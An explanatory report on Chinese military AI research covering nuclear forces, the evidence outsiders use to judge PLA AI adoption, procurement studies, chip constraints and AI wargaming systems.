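# Chinese military AI research in wargaming, sensing and nuclear forces

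## What are China's nuclear forces, and why does its military want AI?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, studies and buys artificial intelligence (AI) for wargames, drones, satellites and other sensors. Its researchers also publish on AI for moving and hiding nuclear missiles, warning of attack, getting warheads past missile defences and shooting down incoming missiles. Meanwhile, China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. Outsiders learn about the AI work mostly from indirect evidence such as journal articles, purchase notices and parades, and a technique described in a journal may take years to enter service or never do so.

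### The PLA and its Rocket Force

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Its high command, the Central Military Commission, is a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping and has authority over nuclear weapons. The Rocket Force, one of the PLA's services, has most of China's land-based missiles, both nuclear and conventional. It began in 1966 as the Second Artillery Corps and became a full service under its present name at the end of 2015, according to *World’s Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (Erickson, 2025). The navy operates the missile submarines and the air force the nuclear bombers. Since a reorganisation in April 2024, the PLA's space, cyber and information-network forces have reported directly to the commission.

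*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists (2026), is the most detailed public account of the nuclear force. It draws on satellite images, parades, official statements and private talks with officials. It describes nine numbered Rocket Force bases. Six run missile operations, and the other three look after the central warhead stockpile, infrastructure and, it seems, training and tests. The six operational bases control about 45 missile brigades, roughly 34 of which have nuclear-capable launchers or will have them soon.

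In peacetime, China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. However, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), raises the possibility that China now occasionally mounts a few warheads on missiles. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi would normally hand warheads to the troops, because corruption investigations have removed much of the Rocket Force's leadership since 2023.

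### How many warheads

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads. SIPRI also estimates about 620, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, but the two estimates are hardly independent, because two of the same researchers wrote SIPRI's chapter, Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The Pentagon, which has secret sources and does not publish its evidence, put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024. Kristensen and colleagues can reach a total above 600 from the launchers they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, so their estimate depends partly on the Pentagon's.

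The Pentagon also forecasts more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It appears to assume that growth continues at the 2019 to 2023 rate, although it reported slower production in 2024. The actual number will depend on how many silos China fills, how many warheads each missile carries and how much plutonium and enriched uranium China produces. Earlier American forecasts give some reason for caution. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted only a little over 200. China's existing stocks of nuclear material would, however, probably be enough for about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. That would be about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile, according to SIPRI, as reported in Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens*.

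### What an attacker could find and hit

China can launch nuclear weapons from silos, vehicles, submarines and aircraft, and these differ most in how an enemy would go about destroying them.

A silo is a hardened vertical shaft that holds one missile. Since 2020 China has built about 320 of them in three northern desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. They are for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which crews can fire quickly because the fuel is already inside. Anyone with commercial satellite pictures can locate every silo, but the silos are about three kilometres apart and beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. An attacker would also have to aim at each one or guess which are empty. Estimates differ on how many are loaded. The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100, while SIPRI speaks of hundreds, according to Defence Industry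 Europe. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial companies and found no widespread loading. They attribute this to the limits of the images and do not treat it as proof that the silos are empty.

A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. Its survival depends on the enemy not knowing where it is, because its armour would not protect it from a nearby nuclear explosion. The Rocket Force keeps launchers in tunnels across wide mountain regions, and Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear power could not destroy them all before some fired back. The most common type, with about 300 launchers, carries the DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres. The DF-26 is dual-capable, meaning it can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and most of its launchers probably have conventional missions.

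At sea, China has six Type 094 submarines with 12 missiles each. A submarine in deep water is normally the hardest nuclear launcher to find, but the first Type 094s were by one estimate about a hundred times louder than the quietest Russian and American boats. In a war the navy would therefore probably keep them in protected waters close to home, which would limit the targets they could hit. From the South China Sea their newest missile cannot reach the continental United States, and from the Bohai Sea in the north it can reach only the north-west. The boats are also often in harbour, and satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six at a naval base or a shipyard.

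The bombers are the smallest part of the force. Kristensen and colleagues cautiously estimate that China has up to 20 nuclear missiles for about 20 H-6N bombers. Only one air force unit, based at Neixiang in central China, has a publicly known nuclear mission. The air force has dug aircraft tunnels into a mountain there. The H-6N lacks intercontinental range, and its airfield is as easy to find as a silo.

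### No first use and second strike

China declares that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, "at any time and under any circumstances". It has held this no-first-use policy since its first nuclear test in 1964. India is the only other country with such a policy, and it attaches conditions, as CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* points out.

Some analysts doubt that China would keep the pledge in every case. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a study for a research centre at the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds that China's doctrine and operations still fit the pledge, but Cheng thinks Chinese leaders would probably consider breaking it if they faced a threat to their existence. Chinese officials have said privately that China could answer a conventional attack on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons.

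A state that keeps such a promise must be able to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Strategists call the retaliation a second strike, and an attack aimed at preventing it, by destroying nuclear weapons before their owner can use them, is counterforce. The number of warheads that reach their targets in a second strike is roughly

N × s × p

where N is the number of warheads before the attack, s is the share that survives it and p is the share of the survivors that gets through missile defences. Take invented values of one in ten for s and one in two for p. A country with 4,000 warheads would still land 200, and a country with 200 would land ten. If better sensors then let the attacker find half of the launchers that had previously escaped, the ten become five. For the larger country the same loss leaves 100, which is still enough to destroy any society. A small force therefore depends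 on hiding in a way that a large one does not.

China is also working on each term in the product. More warheads raise N. Tunnels, decoys and movement raise s. Firing before the enemy's missiles land, which the PLA calls an early warning counterstrike, would also raise s. Manoeuvring warheads raise p. Much of the Chinese research on AI and nuclear forces focuses on s or p, and Chinese worries about American AI are mainly about s.

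### Two readings of the build-up

American officials have described the growth of the arsenal as a "strategic breakout", and some argue that China wants parity, a force equal to that of the United States. Erickson looks beyond the size of the arsenal, arguing that Xi wants nuclear weapons to establish China as a great power, limit what Washington can do and put pressure on Taiwan. In this more alarmed reading, smaller warheads and faster launch procedures would give China more choices at each stage of a conflict.

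Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on little-used Chinese sources to argue that China is applying an old strategy to a new adversary. Chinese leaders have always sized the force against the country they feared most. Mao Zedong reckoned in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany, so the force could be small. By the 1980s it could strike back at Soviet cities. The leadership judged that sufficient and stopped building, although the force had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, then nearly an ally. Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their chief opponent only after 2011, and they decided how large the new force should be during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Zhang argues that their strongest motive was fear that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave China unable to strike back.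 That fear is much older than the silos. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), a US research institute, traces Chinese worry about missile defence and conventional precision weapons back decades.

The numbers support Zhang's view for now. Even 1,500 warheads in 2035, a projection that the Pentagon has stopped repeating, would be less than half of the present American stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the expansion will lead to parity, and Cheng thinks parity is probably not a goal. China's intentions are harder to judge from outside. A silo that protects a retaliatory missile could serve a more ambitious strategy just as well, and the two motives can coexist. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asks whether China still holds to its limited aim, given its interest in launching under attack and its stated wish for a "powerful strategic deterrent". New production of far more plutonium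 than 1,000 warheads require would be a stronger sign of a race for parity than anything now visible.

### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA's interest in AI extends well beyond nuclear weapons and comes from a general theory of how armies modernise, which Xi summed up in 2020 as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, describes mechanisation as acquiring modern weapons in large numbers, informatisation as drawing digital data from those weapons and connecting them, and intelligentisation as using AI to manage the resulting large volume of data, speed up decisions and automate weapons. In air defence, for example, mechanisation supplies the radar and the missiles, informatisation carries the radar picture to a distant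 command post, and intelligentisation adds software that sorts the tracks and proposes which battery should fire. The PLA uses the term "intelligentised warfare" for war in which AI runs through sensing, decisions and weapons.

The stages overlap, and China officially plans to pursue all of them at once. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the US Department of War's annual report to Congress, lists three target dates. By 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary, China wants to speed up the "integrated development" of mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentization. By 2035 it wants military modernisation to be basically complete, and by 2049 it wants "world-class forces". China has not published the detailed requirements for 2027, but the Department of War believes they include the ability to win a war over Taiwan and enough nuclear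 and other strategic power to deter or restrain the United States.

Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025, to learn what the PLA wants from AI. The most common theme was the kill chain, the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it. PLA authors want AI to combine data from land, sea, air and space, coordinate groups of unmanned machines and shorten each step. They also write about supply and maintenance, and they complain of scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who know little about AI. The articles show what military scholars find promising, but Wang and colleagues warn that they are poor evidence of what units can do.

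The PLA may also want AI because it lacks combat experience. It has not fought in decades, and never with its present weapons and organisation. The Department of War reports that Chinese leaders are well aware of this, and that the PLA relies on simulations and wargames to test its plans. This inexperience also makes AI harder to build, because there are few records of real Chinese operations for a program to learn from.

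Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading group. According to *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for steps to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The session covered military modernisation as a whole, including corruption and loyalty to the Party, though some newspapers presented his remarks as a call for more AI. Xinhua did not name any AI system or mention nuclear weapons. The remarks are good evidence that China's top leaders consider an intelligent military a priority, and the word "gradually" suggests that Xi does not regard the system as finished.

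### Three kinds of AI

Most of the Chinese projects that outsiders can examine use one of three techniques, or a mixture of them.

Image and signal recognition programs classify what a sensor picks up. Engineers show a program many labelled examples, such as satellite pictures with and without missile launchers, and adjust its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. The program can then give a new picture, radar echo or sound recording a label and a score for how well that label fits. Someone must choose the minimum score that counts as a detection. Lowering this threshold catches more real targets but raises more false alarms. Accuracy can fall sharply when the input differs from the examples because of bad weather, new camouflage or enemy deception.

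Reinforcement learning teaches a program to act. The program, usually called an agent, observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, then repeats this many thousands or millions of times. It gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring the largest total, which researchers commonly write as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that steers a simulated missile might gain points for a hit and lose them for wasted fuel. Since nobody can fire a million real missiles for practice, the training takes place in a simulator. The agent learns to win under the simulator's rules, including any that are wrong, and it pursues the score exactly as written, even where the designer meant something else.

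A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training it can answer questions, summarise reports, write software, draw up plans and operate other programs. A headquarters could use one to turn a commander's spoken intention into a draft order, or to query a database in ordinary language. Unlike the other two techniques, a language model needs no purpose-built simulator and can attempt tasks it was not specifically trained for. But it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, and an officer who is short of time may be unable to tell them apart.

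## How do outsiders know what the PLA is doing with AI, and how far has it got?

The PLA publishes no list of the AI systems it uses. Most of the indirect evidence shows what the PLA wants and is trying out, and very little shows operational units using AI.

### What each kind of source can prove

Journal articles are the easiest evidence to collect in bulk, because China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese academic database, holds thousands of them. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) points out that their authors write for Chinese colleagues and so have little reason to mislead foreigners. An article can show that someone had an idea, worked out the mathematics or ran a simulation, but not that the PLA adopted the result. The author may be an academic who knows nothing about secret programmes, and an officer who knows about them may not be free to write about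 them. The same limits apply to a New York Times review of Chinese nuclear studies. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treats advice as a veiled complaint. For example, if an author urges China to develop better sensors, Bresnick infers that the present ones are inadequate. This is a reasonable rule for a censored literature, but it will sometimes lead to ordinary advice being counted as evidence of weakness.

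Purchase notices are closer to practice. A unit that publishes one says what it wants, often with technical requirements, a budget and a deadline. The notice proves that somebody in the PLA wanted the product enough to plan to pay for it, but not that any bidder could supply it or that it worked. Secret purchases and the largest ones do not appear. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found no request for a major weapon among more than 9,000 AI-related notices. Those notices are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually because they are sensitive, so readers have to trust its quotations or write to its authors.

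A patent application describes an invention in enough detail for a specialist to follow, and names the people who claim it. But inventors can patent a design that nobody has built, and Chinese universities and companies have often filed patents to earn prestige or subsidies. China also keeps a separate class of defence patents secret.

A military parade shows that a piece of equipment exists, or at least a convincing model of it. Spectators can see the hull or airframe but not the software, which is what matters for AI. State media can reveal more, because a report may name a unit and describe what its soldiers did in an exercise. But editors choose these stories to encourage the troops or impress an enemy, and they rarely report failures.

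US government reports draw on spy satellites, intercepted messages and informants, but readers usually see the conclusions without the evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) report on Chinese AI models, for instance, has one annex on the Chinese developer Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified. Such reports also argue for policies. This one compares Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid to remove from American networks, and recommends building American alternatives. Its facts may be right, but the committee chose them to support its case.

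This evidence is getting harder to collect. In February 2025 Chinese regulators banned people from posting undisclosed military information online, including details of weapons tests, exercises, deployments and unit structure. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, adds that the PLA's authoritative textbooks are becoming scarce or out of date, and that its newspapers are either vague about new technology or full of political jargon. Analysts have to guess at current strategy from old books. The new rules also make it harder to tell why articles about a project stop, since the PLA may have dropped the project or decided it was worth hiding.

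### Five levels of evidence

Claims about Chinese military AI are easier to compare if each one carries a label for how far the system has demonstrably got.

| Level | What outsiders can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written about | Someone has described the idea or design | Chinese authors propose blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to protect military AI from tampering |
| Simulated | A program has done the task in a computer model | An AI pilot beat a PLA airman in a simulated dogfight, according to a 2021 report in the PLA's own newspaper |
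| Ordered | The PLA has invited bids or signed a contract | A PLA notice sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles |
| Displayed | The PLA or a manufacturer has shown the equipment in public | Large unmanned submarines rolled through Beijing in the parade of September 2025 |
| In service | A unit uses the system in its regular work | An air force brigade used the same AI pilot as a training opponent |

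The AI pilot appears twice because each use of a system gets its own level. As a pilot, the program has flown only in a simulator, but the simulator is where it does its job as a sparring partner. The evidence that it is in service is thin, since it comes from PLA publicity about one brigade. "Ordered" covers both invitations to bid and signed contracts. An invitation is much weaker evidence than a contract, and even a contract does not guarantee delivery. Systems also don't always pass through the levels in order. The PLA can parade a drone before it buys many, and a secret system can enter service without leaving a public trace.

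### What the PLA buys

The best public data on the PLA's AI purchases comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET searched more than 66,000 records published by PLA units and state-owned defence companies in 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. The researchers sorted these by hand into seven kinds of use and checked the results with an AI tool, according to CSET's *IBM Watson leaves China in defeat*.

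AI accounted for only about 1.9 per cent of the public PLA contracts awarded between April and November 2020. (The 343 contracts would be only 0.5 per cent of 66,000 records, so the percentage must refer to a smaller set.) CSET thought the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military, but it could estimate only a minimum. The main uses were intelligence analysis, information warfare, predicting equipment faults, and navigation and target recognition for unmanned vehicles. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8 per cent of them appeared on American export control or sanctions lists. Some made a business of buying foreign components and reselling them to sanctioned Chinese military customers. These figures describe the PLA in 2020, before large language models became widely available.

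*China's Military AI Wish List* covers January 2023 to December 2024. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to find AI-related requests, translated them with the model, and then read a large share themselves, checking the Chinese text of those they analysed. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, sensing and targeting, and mostly left robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies. They defined AI broadly, counting data collection and equipment that might only support AI, and tended to include doubtful cases. They did not count requests by technique or military task, because too many were vague or covered several at once.

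The requests range from ambitious forecasting software to routine security equipment, and much of it is the kind of thing a large police force might buy. Some units wanted software that would forecast unrest abroad from news and social media. Others wanted programs to track a target by combining images and radar from several sources, recognise a submarine by its sound, or work out a satellite's orbit. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few were for assessing damage after a strike. One notice was for a library of faked video, audio and images drawn from material in at least ten languages. Another, for guarding military sites, was for more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses.

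Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave the contractor only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is experimenting. They think it pays for many cheap trials, expects some to fail, and quickly learns which are worth pursuing. These terms probably also limit what the PLA gets, because a company can adapt existing software in three to six months but can hardly develop a new system and test it under battlefield conditions. Many notices also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new firms, although the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023.

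The earlier study counted 343 contracts for equipment in 2020, while the later one counted more than 9,000 requests for a very broad range of goods and services over a longer period, 2023 and 2024. The PLA has almost certainly become more interested in AI since 2020, but these differences mean the two studies cannot measure by how much. Neither can show how many of the products reached soldiers and worked.

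### How Chinese experts rate the PLA and the United States

Bresnick also read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, 59 of which discussed obstacles to developing or using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The rest came from other organisations or gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies, so these are mostly the views of insiders, though Bresnick does not claim that commanders listen to them.

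Most of these authors thought the United States was ahead. A group from Tsinghua University, one of China's best, described Chinese military AI as still in its infancy. Bresnick suspects that description is too harsh.

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, an earlier CSET study (2020), gives a reason to discount such comparisons. It examined 58 articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020, and found that the writers tended to overestimate American military AI. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of what the United States would spend and deploy. CSET likened this overestimate to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did. The Chinese writers worried especially about an American anti-ship missile with AI guidance, programs that find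 and exploit flaws in computer networks, and software that helps commanders make decisions.

CSET judged the Chinese claims against public reporting, which would miss any secret American programme, so some claims that seem exaggerated may be correct guesses. But the Chinese authors also had a motive to exaggerate the American lead, since they often cited it as grounds for more Chinese research and investment. Their fears could shape what China builds even if they were wrong, because a government that overrates its enemy's ability to find missiles will spend more on hiding them or on building extra.

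### Data, testing and trust

The writers Bresnick studied were better placed to judge problems at home. One of the largest was the PLA's shortage of combat data. Exercises provide some data, but they lack the scale and intensity of war, so a program trained on them may behave differently in battle. Even real combat data would be hard to label, because confusion and enemy deception can leave people unsure what a sensor detected. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it, and others described difficulty sharing data between services.

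The authors suggested that engineers could get round the shortage by using methods that learn from a few examples, adapting a program trained on a similar task, generating artificial data or hiring commercial firms that have better data. These remedies suit some jobs better than others. A program can learn what a ship looks like from civilian satellite pictures, but no civilian archive shows how an American fleet would hide, jam and deceive in a war with China.

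The same gap weakens testing, where the authors also found the PLA's practices and technical standards lacking. Testers need realistic conditions to find out where a program fails. If their trials resemble the exercises the program learned from, it will pass them but may still fail in combat.

Many of the Chinese writers also distrusted the technology, contrary to some American accounts of Chinese enthusiasm. They noted that neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI, produce answers that are hard to explain, and that an enemy can design inputs to fool the networks. They feared that an unreliable system might kill civilians, fire on Chinese forces or widen a war. One article warned of the risks of using poorly understood algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. Research has continued despite these doubts. CSET reported in 2021 that some PLA officers had serious reservations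 about lethal autonomous weapons while laboratories linked to the PLA were working on target recognition and fire control that could be used in such weapons.

PLA leaders also have a reason to press on with AI that has little to do with the quality of the software. According to Probasco and colleagues, they see AI as a way to make up for weak decision-making among their officers. This is risky because the officers who must notice the program's mistakes are the ones whose judgement the leadership already doubts. The writers in Bresnick's study were aware of the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

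Chinese authors also complained about sensors and communications. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry association wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones. Others described how hard it was to combine radar, sonar and optical data, or to send large amounts of drone video over military links. Some proposed using more sensors to compensate for their lower quality. All these complaints date from 2022 or earlier, and China may since have fixed some of the hardware, though it could not have fixed the lack of combat data in the same way.

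### Chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, and many of the best come from the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), released on 18 November by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body set up by Congress, covers China's efforts to control its own supply, among other subjects. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the commission found that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia's advanced chips despite the controls, and that Chinese alternatives from Huawei and Cambricon lagged behind American products.

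According to a Taiwanese news account, *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), purchase records show that units linked to the PLA repeatedly sought four of Nvidia's high-end chips between 2019 and 2025, for cyber security, AI development and nuclear simulation. The account also reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, recently bought Nvidia's H200 chips and rented computing power. Chinese companies also used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, a practice that Washington moved to restrict in the same week. "Nuclear simulation" could mean ordinary physics calculations, such as modelling an explosion, so the term is not evidence that the PLA is using AI to plan nuclear strikes.

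Chinese developers have nevertheless kept producing strong models, and more of them now use Chinese chips. In June, Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that more laboratories were trying domestic chips for the earlier stages of training. By December, China Telecom had trained a model with 285 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on 8,192 Huawei chips, and Meituan, a food delivery company, had trained one on 50,000 Chinese processors. Both figures come from 정 (2026), *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, a South Korean article that draws on the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

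Chi and Xu (2026) acknowledged the shortage in the Global Times article *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. They quoted the founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, who gave his newest model 50 marks out of 100 and named computing power as the main constraint. His engineers had responded by redesigning the whole system, which he said was 55 times as efficient as two months earlier.

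The House Homeland Security Committee accepts that Chinese models perform close to the best in the world, but it attributes much of the progress to copying. Developers can ask an American model large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. If the committee is right, China's civilian laboratories depend on American models as well as American chips. The PLA would still benefit, because copied abilities would be as useful to it as original ones.

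A shortage of chips probably matters most for the PLA's largest ambitions, such as running big models for many headquarters at once or combining live data from hundreds of sensors. It matters much less for narrower projects, such as a program that recognises ships in drone pictures, which needs far less computing power. Many of the projects in the purchase notices are of this kind. Even with more chips, the PLA would still lack combat data, so lifting the controls would remove only one of its difficulties.

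### Purges, corruption and inexperience

Good software also needs an organisation that can use it. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) examine whether the PLA is ready for battle in *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The title is a Chinese expression for the slackness that develops in an army during a long peace. They interviewed military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly, which gave them a kind of evidence that journals and purchase notices do not provide.

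They found that Xi's purges had removed many operational commanders, including members of the Central Military Commission, and that it was unclear whether the replacements were as good at fighting as at showing loyalty. They also described defective equipment, false training certificates, invented maintenance records and inflated evaluations. Such practices could directly damage AI. *Harnessed Lightning* identified fault prediction as one of the main uses of AI, in which a program learns from old repair logs to predict when a part is likely to break. If technicians made up the logs, the program would learn from false data, and its users might not find out until the equipment failed.

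PLA units also have two leaders, a military commander and a political commissar. Jones and colleagues think this could cause disagreement and slow the response in a war. AI can speed up attack proposals, but it cannot make the two leaders agree. Jones and colleagues also expect the PLA to struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing unplanned targets, such as a ship that has just changed course. PLA writers hope AI will help most with this task. If this assessment is correct, PLA projects had not solved the problem by November 2026.

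Jones and colleagues set out to find weaknesses because they thought other studies dwelt on strengths. They say that China has improved in almost every area and that the United States too would face serious trouble in a major war. Their witnesses have also seen the PLA only in peacetime, when it has good reason to hide its best methods.

### Has progress been faster than expected?

Some American officials gave a more worrying account in early December 2026 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of defence officials, politicians and contractors. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, said China was creating its own version of the US military's Joint Fires Network, a "kill web" that lets many sensors pass targets to many weapons. Trevithick (2026) reports in *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks* that Rounds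 said China had been adding AI to its version over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". On the same panel, the Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, was asked where the PLA had advanced most in five years, and began by saying the list was probably long. Horacio Rozanski, the head of the defence contractor Booz Allen, said Nvidia's advanced chips could go into weapons, which is true but does not show that China has put them there.

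Rounds gave no supporting detail, but his remark deserves more weight than an ordinary politician's because members of the intelligence committee see secret evidence. However, American officials with secret evidence have overestimated China before, as in the 1984 forecast of its warheads. And if American agencies had expected very little, even moderate progress would have surprised them.

The public studies cannot refute Rounds. CSET's purchase data stops at the end of 2024 and Bresnick's articles at the end of 2022, so neither could show a leap in 2026. The CSIS study is recent, but it deals largely with command, training and honesty, which change more slowly than software. The PLA may well have connected its sensors and weapons faster than Washington expected and still be poorly prepared to use the network in a war. Repeated large orders for one system, or accounts of several units using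 it in exercises, would be better public evidence of a leap than anything CSET found in the notices of 2023 and 2024.

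## How does the PLA use AI in wargames?

In a military wargame, people play opposing commanders and make decisions about imaginary forces, and rules or umpires decide the results. Officers use wargames to practise command, look for flaws in a plan and study how an enemy might respond. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The first day covers a six-month crisis, and the second has two turns that each cover a month. The students playing the game see a digital map of their own forces and only those enemy forces they could realistically have found.

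A computer simulation may have no players. It runs the same battle many times and records how often each side wins. AI combines wargames with simulations, because a program can take a player's place and play far more games than any group of officers has time for.

The PLA has not fought a war in decades, so it has more reason than most armies to value practice in wargames. *Learning Without Fighting*, a 2019 China Brief article, traces Chinese military work with expert systems (programs that follow rules written by specialists) back to the late 1980s. It also describes newer hopes for a more capable "blue force", the PLA's name for the side that plays the enemy in an exercise, and for games that officers could use to "design" future wars. Cociani writes in *China's military-civil fusion aids the growth of wargames* that computer wargames have become popular with Chinese students, think tanks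 and research institutes as well as the PLA, and that national competitions take place every year.

Researchers worked on simpler games before they turned to wargames. 謝 (2021), in *From Chess to Warfighting*, a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, describes a progression from chess to Go and then to real-time strategy games such as StarCraft. 謝 argues that a program must be shown to work in a computer wargame before it can contribute to real military decisions.

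### How an AI wargame works

The clearest public account of how these wargame systems work is the China Institute of Command and Control's *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), a technical standard that took effect on 27 November 2025. The Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed it. A training base of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and a research institute of a state defence electronics company helped draft it. The standard's stated purposes are defence education, emergency drills and business games, although its sample software is for land warfare. It does not show how the PLA's secret systems work, but some of the same organisations probably build both the public and the secret systems.

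To set up a game, the operator chooses the terrain, the forces, the rules and the conditions for victory. Each piece represents a unit such as a tank, a squad or an aircraft, and has a position, health and a limited ability to move. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* that the sides are often unequal. In a typical fight over an objective, blue has more tanks, while red, which normally represents the PLA, has weaker forces but better reconnaissance, such as a loitering munition that can search from the air.

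The server sends each side only its own picture of the battle. The director, who runs the game, is the only one who sees everything. Hills, woods and distance hide units, so a player has to guess where the enemy is and what it intends.

Each program then receives the current picture and returns a list of orders, each with a unit, an action, a target and details such as speed or firepower. The standard's sample actions include moving, firing, boarding vehicles, seizing a position, jamming and laying mines. The server collects the orders from all sides, applies the rules and produces a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the game ends. Yin and colleagues say such a game involves thousands of decisions, compared with about 150 for a player in Go.

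Combat results depend partly on dice. An attack's strength is calculated and adjusted for the circumstances, then used with a roll of two dice to look up a result, which is adjusted again. The same attack can destroy a squad or do nothing. Destroyed units do not return, so one unlucky roll can lose the game, and training a program on results may wrongly penalize a decision because of a bad roll.

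The final score typically adds up points for positions held, units still alive and enemy units destroyed. In training, the game and the programs run together in memory, without graphics or a network, and restart after each game. A program usually learns through self-play, fighting earlier versions of itself while reinforcement learning shifts it towards the choices that scored well. To save time, many copies play at once and send their records to a central learner, which updates the program and sends it back to them.

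Self-play works less well in wargames than in Go. Tactics can beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so a program that defeats its predecessor may still lose to an older version. The sides are also unequal, and the weaker one can lose so often that it learns little. Yin and colleagues, who finished their article in 2021, knew of no published work that had solved the problems of unequal sides and the large role of chance in wargames. Most programs in Chinese competitions at that time followed rules that their makers had written after watching how good human players played, and did not learn from self-play.

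The 2025 standard also supports large language models. Software turns the picture into a written description and a simplified image, the model replies in ordinary language, and another program converts the reply into orders. The sample kit includes adapters for GPT and LLaMA, two American model families.

### The known systems

The table gives the highest evidence level that public sources support for each system. A public match counts as a display.

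| System | Maker | Purpose | Date | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet 1.0 | Institute of Automation | Playing against human teams | 2017 | Displayed |
| Xiao Yi | China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology | Aerospace decision games | 2018 | Displayed |
| AlphaWar | Institute of Automation | Playing against people and programs | 2020 | Displayed |
| War Skull, second generation | PLA, exact developer unclear | Wargaming against varied opponents | 2020 | Written about |
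| Tianji | DataExa | Planning, intelligence and simulation | 2023 | Displayed; in service according to its maker |
| Link to Ernie Bot and Spark | PLA Information Engineering University | Predicting an enemy's moves | 2024 | Simulated |
| "AI commander" | PLA National Defense University | Standing in for a senior commander | 2024 | Simulated |
| DeepSeek scenario generator | Xi'an Technological University | Producing battle scenarios | 2025 | Simulated |
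| Language-model player | Institute of Automation | Commanding larger land battles | 2025 | Simulated |

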